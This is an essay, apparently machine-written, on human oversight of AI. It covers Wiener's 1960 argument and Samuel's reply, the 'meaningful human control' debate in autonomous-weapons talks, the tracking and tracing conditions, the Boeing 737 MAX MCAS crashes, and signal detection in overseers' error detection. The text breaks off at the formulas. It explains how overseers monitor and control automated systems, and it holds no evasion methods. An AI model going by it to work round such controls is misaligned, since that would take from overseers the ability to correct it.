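# Human Oversight of AI: Staying Informed Enough to Keep Control and Weighing Consequences Before Deployment

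## The argument for informed human control

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce harm. A bank that scores loan applications by computer may assign an overseer, an employee who watches the scores and can set aside any that look wrong. Even a diligent overseer can fail without knowing enough about the system. The argument for informed human control is that people keep control of an AI system only while they understand it well enough to notice trouble and act in time, and that where they cannot act in time, they must judge the likely consequences before they switch it on. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made both parts of this argument in 1960, using checkers-playing machines as his main example. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later.

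### Moments and positions of oversight

People can oversee an AI system before, during and after its use. Before use, they decide whether the system should do the job, test it, and set limits on what it may do. A bank, for example, can try its scoring system on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. During use, an overseer watches the system's outputs and can override them by replacing, stopping or reversing them. At the bank, a clerk can query a score on the day it is given. After use, people review the records, repair what damage they can, and change or retire the system. If an auditor finds a year later that the system turned down sound applicants from one district, the bank can reopen their files. People can leave more to review after use when the harm is reversible, as it is for the bank, than when it is irreversible, as in a missile strike.

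Writers on oversight use three stock phrases for the person's role. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop lets the system act, watches it, and can stop it. A human in command decides whether and how an organisation uses the system. Approving every output limits the system to its reviewer's reading speed, so organisations that want speed have a reason to move the person from in the loop to on the loop. Approval may also protect less than it seems to, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Having a person on the loop keeps the speed, but control then depends on that person noticing problems in time, which Wiener doubted people could count on.

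### Wiener's premises

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. American manufacturers were adopting computers quickly, going from seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued against a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it and that they can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. His argument is scattered over four pages of *Science*, so it is set out in order below.

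1. Machines perform some tasks faster than people can come to understand how the machines perform them.
2. Criticism that arrives after a machine has done its work cannot prevent the damage.
3. So, if people are to ward off disaster, their understanding of their machines must develop in step with the machines' performance.
4. The ability to stop a machine is not enough, since a person also needs the information that shows when to stop it.
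5. Where people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they must make sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Premise 1 is easy to overstate, because it can hold even if machines are no more intelligent than people and people can eventually understand them. Wiener did think that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, but he wrote that even machines that in no way exceed human intelligence often exceed people in the performance of tasks. He also allowed that people may eventually be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he worried that they might do so long after the machine has finished. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with tools, make the premise easier to believe now than it was then, because an agent can take more steps in an hour than its user can check.

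Premise 2 is almost trivially true when damage is permanent. Wiener describes a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. The premise matters less when damage is reversible, because the bank can still reopen its files after late criticism.

Wiener did not say how much understanding counts as "in step" in premise 3. He probably meant that people must understand enough to foresee unwanted consequences while the machine is still running and they can still prevent them. He cannot have meant that they must understand every operation, since he thought that the new programming methods already kept designers and operators from effectively understanding many stages of a machine's reasoning. He also did not say who must have this understanding. Philosophers later took up that question with the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person understood the system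 and their own responsibility for it.

Wiener drew on neurophysiology to support premise 4. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he receives no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine could similarly have a working switch but not know when to use it. His business example is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

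Nothing in this factory moves too fast for the human eye. The owner could have stopped it on any morning of those six months, and what he lacked was a signal. Speed in Wiener's argument is therefore relative. It is a comparison between how quickly harm builds up and how quickly news of it reaches someone who can act. Wiener gave no formula, but a simple inequality captures the comparison. Let *d* be the time from the start of the trouble until the overseer notices it, *a* the time the overseer takes to decide and act, and *T* the time from the start of the trouble until the damage is past repair. Oversight during use can prevent that damage only if

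*d* + *a* < *T*.

For the driver heading at the wall, *T* is so short that an ordinary human reaction takes up all of it. For the bottle-maker, *T* is months, but *d* is even longer. A better off switch would shorten *a* but not *d*.

A sceptic may say that the owner was merely careless, since he could have learned enough by looking into the warehouse once. Wiener might well have agreed. In a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger from machines was essentially "intellectual laziness", and he again discussed the automatic factory that can make more than its whole market can consume. But premise 4 gives us reason to expect such carelessness. If the machinery runs without its owner, nothing in his daily work takes him to the warehouse, so somebody has to have the job of looking.

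The bottle factory also illustrates premise 5, because the machine did what its owner had programmed it to do. He had specified productivity when he wanted profit. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as spoken. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener feared that a learning machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons would be just as literal. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games and define victory themselves. If their definition didn't include the survival of their own side, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as victory but destroyed them.

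The book also explains why getting the purpose right beforehand is the harder course. Wiener observed that people ordinarily reach their goals by feedback, comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back if the two diverge. When a machine contains the whole feedback process and nobody can inspect it until the end, its designers have to foresee every step. He would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He was also wary of failsafe devices, which make a breakdown harmless, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. Engineers can build one against a danger they understand, but it has very little value against a danger nobody has recognised. Premise 5 is therefore a poor substitute for premises 3 and 4, because people who rely on it need the most foresight in the cases where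 they will learn the least along the way.

At the end of the 1960 article, Wiener compared fifty years in the development of science to a day in an individual's life, and concluded that a single scientist can see only a small part of where the work is going. Scientists believe that incomplete knowledge is better than none, he wrote, but it does not follow that putting new powers to use faster is better. He wanted people to "exert the full strength of our imagination" to consider where the full use of those powers may lead. He gave no rule for how much imagining is enough, so the demand could justify almost any delay or almost none. In the 1964 interview he accepted that nobody can unlearn how to build computers, but added that people who make a new weapon need not use it immediately.

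### Samuel's reply

Samuel was well placed to answer Wiener, because checkers-playing machines were Wiener's chief evidence that machines can escape their makers' complete control. In a 1959 paper, Samuel had reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He did not think this supported Wiener's fears. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in *Science* in September 1960 (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote. He thought anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or deny that human will exists. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the new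 field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

The point about will counts against a comparison in Wiener's article that is not among the five premises. Wiener recalled the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines taking control of mankind, and he compared the intelligent machine with a clever Greek slave who dominates his duller Roman owner. Hong reads the article largely as an announcement that the domination Butler imagined had become real. A slave has purposes of his own and a checkers program has none, so Arthur Samuel was entitled to object to the comparison. But none of the five premises mentions a will, so they don't depend on the comparison, and the bottle-maker can still lose his money to a machine that has no purposes of its own.

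Samuel's doctrine even supports premise 5. If a machine's purposes are only those that people specified, the machine will act on any mistake in the specification, so people should look for mistakes before they start. Samuel and Wiener held similar views on the source of the danger. In draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) quoted the remark that the dangers of the machine are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and judged the conclusion still valid. In the same comments, he described Wiener's later worry about automation as almost paranoid.

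They did disagree over premise 3. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, sets out Samuel's position at length. Samuel held that to teach a machine to be intelligent, people need a higher order of understanding than the one they are trying to reproduce. He thought machines might one day modify their own rules or design more powerful machines, but only after someone had shown them how, and that people's control would increase with their understanding. If this is right, premise 3 is true but nobody needs to insist on it, because a machine's performance can never get ahead of people's understanding.

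Samuel's own program is a counterexample, or nearly one. He gave it the rules of checkers, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features of the game that might matter. Samuel explained that the correct weights of these features were unknown and unspecified, as were their signs, which determine whether a feature counts for or against a player. The program found both by playing. Samuel had put in a method for finding a policy, and it produced a policy he had not known. He can be said to have put in everything that came out only if "put in" covers consequences that nobody has worked out, and those were the consequences that worried Wiener.

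Samuel also conceded most of premise 1. According to Burck, he said he lost to the machine because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Someone who needs years to retrace an analysis cannot criticise it during the game. Samuel could have answered that an overseer can judge a result without retracing the analysis. This is true in checkers, where the board shows who has won, but it helps the bottle-maker less, who sees the result too late.

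He allowed one apparent exception to his rule, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought anyone building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Developers today do not copy the brain, but they train networks with enormous numbers of adjustable connections, and no one writes out the rules such a network uses to reach an answer. The later history of the field has favoured Wiener's view that people can build a machine without understanding it.

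Burck objected on different grounds to a warning much like Wiener's from David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler. They expected military computers to react so fast that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck complained that such warnings are based on supposition rather than experience and assume that people will take the worst possible course. He argued that a business that handed its judgment over to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. In 1981 Samuel added that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good.

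This was probably a fair verdict on the first two decades, but those years were a weak test of the premises, which concern machines that act too fast for correction or whose effects nobody can reverse. Much of the computing then was bookkeeping and data processing. Competition punishes the bottle-maker for mistakes that hurt his own business, but it does much less about mistakes that harm other people, and it acts only after the event. Some of the experience that Burck found lacking has also begun to arrive. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) connects Wiener's point about speed with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, a drop later blamed on computerised trading programs. One crash cannot establish a general argument, but it shows that the worry had some basis outside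 fables.

### Two separate claims

Wiener's argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first, from premises 1 to 4, is that people must stay informed while a system is running. This depends largely on human abilities and working arrangements, and researchers can test it by having people oversee a system that makes mistakes and counting how many they catch. The second, from premise 5 and the closing appeal to imagination, is that people must weigh the consequences before they start the system. This is harder to test because a harm that foresight prevented leaves little evidence.

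A person may accept either claim and doubt the other. Someone who trusts overseers to notice and stop every serious error in time has little reason to spend months studying consequences beforehand, while someone who expects overseers to act too late will rely almost entirely on making the right decision about whether to deploy the system (put it to use on real tasks). The more often overseers miss errors, the more depends on judgment before deployment, and Wiener's own remarks on foresight give little reason to expect that judgment to be good.

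## What makes human control meaningful

Wiener's bottle-maker has a working switch but doesn't know when to use it, so he controls his factory in name only. In 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand what he lacks, which they called "meaningful human control". Philosophers have since defined the phrase. A system is under meaningful human control if the whole arrangement of people, rules and machine responds to human reasons, and if someone who understands the arrangement can fairly bear responsibility for it. This definition specifies who has to understand the machine, which Wiener had left open, but is less clear about how well they have to understand it.

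### A phrase from the weapons debate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In early 2013 the British position on such weapons was unclear. Ministers had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that only a small technical step separated a drone that reports targets to a supervisor from one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that the step would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a person always sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. A promise of human control therefore rules out very little if it doesn't specify what the person must control.

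Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said has three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. An operator has to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

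*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also bases control "first and foremost" on knowledge of the weapon, its effects and the situation on the ground. It credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control", and notes that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from it. The omission matters because a naval officer who understands an anti-missile gun, and decides where and for how long its sensors run, arguably controls the gun without controlling each shot.

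Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" at a UN meeting in May 2014, and its use soon spread beyond weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) applied it to self-driving cars because, they argued, transport accidents, health care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

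### The weapons talks after November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block what most others want. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the conference gave the treaty's group of governmental experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts will continue to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be binding.

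This was less than most states wanted. The UN Secretary-General had hoped for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

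States also dispute what control consists of. The CCW GGE's *Rolling Text*, the experts' draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but "context-appropriate" leaves the disagreement unresolved. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin from campaigners who follow the talks, records that delegates were asked whether people may exercise this judgement indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If so, a commander who approves an area and a time window in the morning has exercised control over an afternoon attack that nobody looked at. Article 36's original demand would rule this out wherever the afternoon's attacks need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

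Delegates also disagreed over whether the requirement is new. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the experts' chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested a new duty. In September, as the experts were finishing their report, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment establish no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced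 fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down".

The requirement of knowledge seems to have fared better. The August draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that prohibition and linked it to demands elsewhere in the draft for predictability and explainability (ICRC, 2026). Presenting the final report, the chair said that its measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. States have therefore agreed, in a text that does not yet bind them, that somebody must be able to foresee what the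 weapon will do, though they cannot agree on when a person must act.

### From free will to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, thought that policymakers and engineers were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory from which to work out what to require or build. They found one in the debate on free will, where philosophers ask what sort of control makes a person responsible for an action. Compatibilists answer that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, as long as they have rational control over what they do. This suits the study of machines because a compatibilist has no reason to think that people stop being responsible whenever they delegate part of a decision to a device.

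John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a theory of this kind in 1998. In their account, a person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism, or process, that leads to it meets two conditions. First, the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and would do so, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that he ought to help but be unable to go out, so he lacks guidance control over staying in. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which means that they have taken responsibility for it, aware that their choices have effects and that other people may blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and can't blame it afterwards.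 A brainwashed person may also respond to reasons, but doesn't meet the second condition because the reasons are the brainwasher's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then counted the machine as part of the mechanism. When a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the mechanism includes both the commander's reasoning and the weapon's software, and guidance control has to hold for all of it. They recast responsiveness to reasons as the tracking condition and ownership as the tracing condition.

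Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts. To say what responding to a fact involves, the two philosophers borrowed a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be the fact that children are present at a target. A targeting system tracks *P* if

- it would register *P* if *P* were true, and
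- it would not register *P* if *P* were false.

A system can have a perfect record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes on new pictures, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. No system responds correctly in every circumstance, so they allow a threshold of reliability that depends on the system's purpose. They also point out that designers can meet the condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

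A system that tracks someone's reasons can still behave badly. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to his reasons, so he is in control of it and guilty of an unlawful attack.

Tracing makes human control depend on what people know. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when he crashes, but we still hold him responsible because we trace the crash back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would drive. With a complex machine, we may trace responsibility to other people, such as a designer or an inspector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that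 others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The most important requirement is that the same person understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits exactly but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders may accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone means well, nobody both sees the danger and considers it their job to prevent it. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility.

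The definition of tracing has no time requirement, which Wiener would have insisted on because his argument was about time. An engineer who understood the system perfectly when she designed it could satisfy the definition years later, even if the people operating it have seconds to act and no idea what is happening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that tracing is supposed to guarantee people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and not only someone to blame, but that purpose goes beyond their definition.

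### Designers' properties and overseers' conditions

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), turned tracking and tracing into four properties that developers can design for, using automated vehicles and hiring software as examples. They ask developers to define a moral operational design domain, an explicit statement of the circumstances in which the system may operate, based on moral as well as technical grounds, and to keep the system inside it. This limits what tracking requires, so developers need to show only that a hiring program responds to the reasons that arise in the kinds of decision it may make, not to every reason that could bear on a job application.

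They also want the people and the machine to have compatible representations of each other and of their situation. This fails when a driver thinks the car is watching for pedestrians but its software leaves that to the driver. The remaining two properties concern responsibility. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and there should be explicit links between what the system does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Requiring responsibility to match ability and authority adds to the tracing condition, which an organisation could otherwise satisfy by blaming a junior employee who understood the risk but had no power to act on it.

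Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only with sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A bank clerk who reviews loan scores, for example, needs a way to set a score aside (causal power). She also needs to see the applicant's file and know something about how the scoring goes wrong (epistemic access). If she is exhausted or frightened of her manager, she may lack the self-control to act on her decision that a score is wrong. If she only wants to clear her queue, she lacks fitting intentions.

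According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Intentions are their most useful addition, because a clerk who understands the system and her responsibility but doesn't care could still satisfy the definition of tracing. Their account also applies to a particular person at a particular time, so it supplies some of the urgency that tracing leaves out. But people can easily use it to blame an individual overseer for faults that somebody built into the system long before.

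### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how one of these conditions can be met without another. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) involved in the crashes was conventional flight-control software, not AI, but investigators have documented in unusual detail who knew about it and who could stop it. Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

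On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with the electric trim switches on his control column, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less strongly. Shortly afterwards, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

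The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had the power to act, because two cockpit switches cut the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, but they lacked the knowledge that would have led them to use the switches. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, used those switches and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, which the investigators named as a contributing factor. The previous crew landed in Jakarta hours before the crash, but their log entry omitted important parts of what had happened, including their use of the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what they knew.

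Boeing had most of the knowledge. Its engineers knew how MCAS worked, and they had raised the furthest it could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. In Wiener's terms, Boeing had evidence that pilots might not notice and act in time, but it certified the aircraft on the assumption that they would.

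Even Boeing's knowledge was incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would cope with the stabiliser's movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. A false sensor reading also makes the control column vibrate and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so Boeing's test pilots faced an easier problem than the Lion Air crew did.

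The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the aircraft or required more training. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments and that its staff did not fully understand how the system had changed. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

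MCAS failed the tracking condition. With a faulty sensor, it would push the nose down whether or not the nose was high, so like the wolf classifier, it responded to a proxy instead of the fact that mattered. It also responded poorly to the pilots' reasons. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic trim in the opposite direction, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, and MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming. The design also fell short on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties. Boeing had first meant MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds without adequately reassessing what could go wrong there. The pilots had no representation of the software, and Boeing relied on an unrealistic representation of the pilots. The crew was responsible, as the last safeguard, for handling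 a failure that nobody had described to them.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. Some people at Boeing were surely in a position to understand what MCAS could do, and they must have known that others would blame Boeing for a crash. A generous reading of the definition would count that as enough, which seems to me a reason to reject that reading. A stricter reading requires someone who did understand the danger and regarded it as theirs to prevent, and the investigations give little sign of such a person. The engineers counted on the pilots, who had never received the information they needed. This is very close to the example of the programmers and the commanders.

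The crews in the two crashes lacked different conditions from Sterz and colleagues' list. The pilots of flight 610 had causal power and fitting intentions, but they lacked epistemic access, and the alarms severely strained their self-control. By the time of flight 302, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the cutout switches. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) indicates that the crew did so but then could not turn the manual trim wheel. The aircraft was flying very fast, and the load on the tail probably made the wheel too heavy to turn. The electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This crew had better information but lost causal power. The US safety board objected that Ethiopia's final report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. The objection has some force, but it is also consistent with this analysis, because a crew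 that understood the problem sooner would have had more time to slow down.

When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the changes addressed several conditions for meaningful control. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once per event. Pilots can always overpower it with the control column, and they have to train for its failure in a simulator.

### Whose reasons, whose understanding, and whose definition

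Any machine tracks somebody's reasons to some extent, so the tracking condition is of little use until we know whose reasons count. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp asks which reasons are the relevant ones. MCAS shows why this matters. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like older 737s, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training, and MCAS served Boeing's reasons fairly well before the sensor failed. The pilots, however, wanted to climb, and the regulators wanted a safe aircraft.

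Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that their definition does not specify whose reasons a system must track. The relevant reasons may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, and choosing among them is a moral decision. An automated car, for instance, should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities rather than its owner's interpretation of them. This reply is fair, but engineers cannot test whether a system meets the tracking condition until someone has made the moral decision, and people who disagree about that decision will disagree about whether the system is under control. This problem matters least in disasters. Nobody at Boeing, in the cockpit or at the FAA had any reason to want the plane's nose pushed down at low altitude when it was not too high to begin with, so MCAS failed the tracking condition whichever of these people's reasons are used.

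The tracing condition has a different weakness. Organisations can meet it on paper by appointing a responsible person, having them sign a statement that they understand the system, and changing nothing else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's argument that if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch an autonomous weapon, the weapon is under sufficient control and any misuse is traceable to them. In reply, they cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to assess first, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy will tamper with its software, and whether anyone could deactivate it at once. A general may still lack this understanding even if a rule requires it.

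The reply is right, but the definition makes it harder to defend than it should be. "In a position to understand" can describe someone who has a manual but hasn't read it. Pilots who moved to the MAX from older 737s had completed an approved computer-based course and were formally qualified to fly it. A better test would be to ask the responsible person what the system will do in various unfamiliar situations. Any airline could have tested its pilots this way on a failed sensor if Boeing had told it what to ask about.

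Critics most often complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to bind anyone. UNIDIR replies that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". But a strict definition would condemn weapons that states have no intention of giving up, so states have an incentive to keep it loose. UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who observed that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that delegates heard in May 2014.

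I think the vagueness is a serious problem in the weapons talks and a smaller one elsewhere. A vague standard can bind people if someone has the authority to rule that a particular arrangement falls short of it. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and they did so in March 2019 without first agreeing on a definition of control. In civilian life, human oversight of AI is increasingly a legal duty that courts and regulators can interpret. For autonomous weapons, there is no comparable authority above the states that use them. If each state may choose its own forms of control, as Russia proposes, it will also judge whether its own control is meaningful.

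## How an overseer detects and corrects errors

To reduce harm, an overseer must receive information about the problem, judge that something is wrong, and intervene in a way that improves the outcome. Different steps failed in the two 737 MAX crashes. The Lion Air crew lacked information, while the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not make their intervention work.

### From information to outcome

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor the effects. Its framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system and the people who use it, such as a radiologist who reads head scans with software that flags possible bleeding. The oversight layer contains the people who watch this work for trouble and can step in, such as a senior radiologist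 who audits the diagnoses. The layers consist of roles, so one person can belong to both. A radiologist who reads a scan is doing the task, and when she overrules the software she is also overseeing it.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer by what the overseer looks at. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when the radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks. For example, a developer may notice that the software's performance has drifted and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use reports from patients to insist on retraining.

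Each of these overseers can see errors that the others cannot. The radiologist can spot a bleed that the software missed, but cannot tell from one scan that the software is missing more bleeds than it did last month. The developer, who does not see the patient, can see that trend. They therefore depend on each other's reports. A correction that nobody fully reports helps only once, as happened on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed.

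Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring example in which an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only a score of 41% has no sign that anything went wrong, so the example includes a tool that warns of bad audio and badly transcribed words. The manager must still notice the warning and interpret it correctly, since a bad transcript doesn't prove that the applicant deserved a higher score. Then the manager needs the authority, skill and time to assess the applicant without the AI. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down everyone's duties in this example, they found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave the job to the other.

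Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly requires oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By this standard, oversight is not effective if a manager catches a bad score but replaces it with an equally bad judgment.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

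Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues list in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and must be aware enough of the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the overseer identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the overseer intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the system together outperform either by itself.

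The order is debatable, since a driver who must take over a car within seconds may have a harder job than a teacher who spends an afternoon looking for mistakes in an AI system's grading. But the distinction between error detection and synergy is useful, because an overseer can be good at finding errors and still make the results worse by overriding correct outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They propose analysing detection with signal detection theory, which offers a way to separate an overseer's success at finding errors from their mistakes in overriding correct outputs.

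### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people or machines tell a signal from background noise. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to people who work alongside automatic alarms on flight decks and in power plant control rooms. In AI oversight, the signal is a wrong output.

Suppose a bank's computer approves or refuses loans and a clerk reviews its decisions. Wrong decisions tend to look more suspicious to her than right ones, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd. She has to choose a level of suspicion and override every decision above it.

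Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong decisions that she overrides. Her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right decisions that she overrides. From these two rates we can calculate how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones and where she draws the line:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

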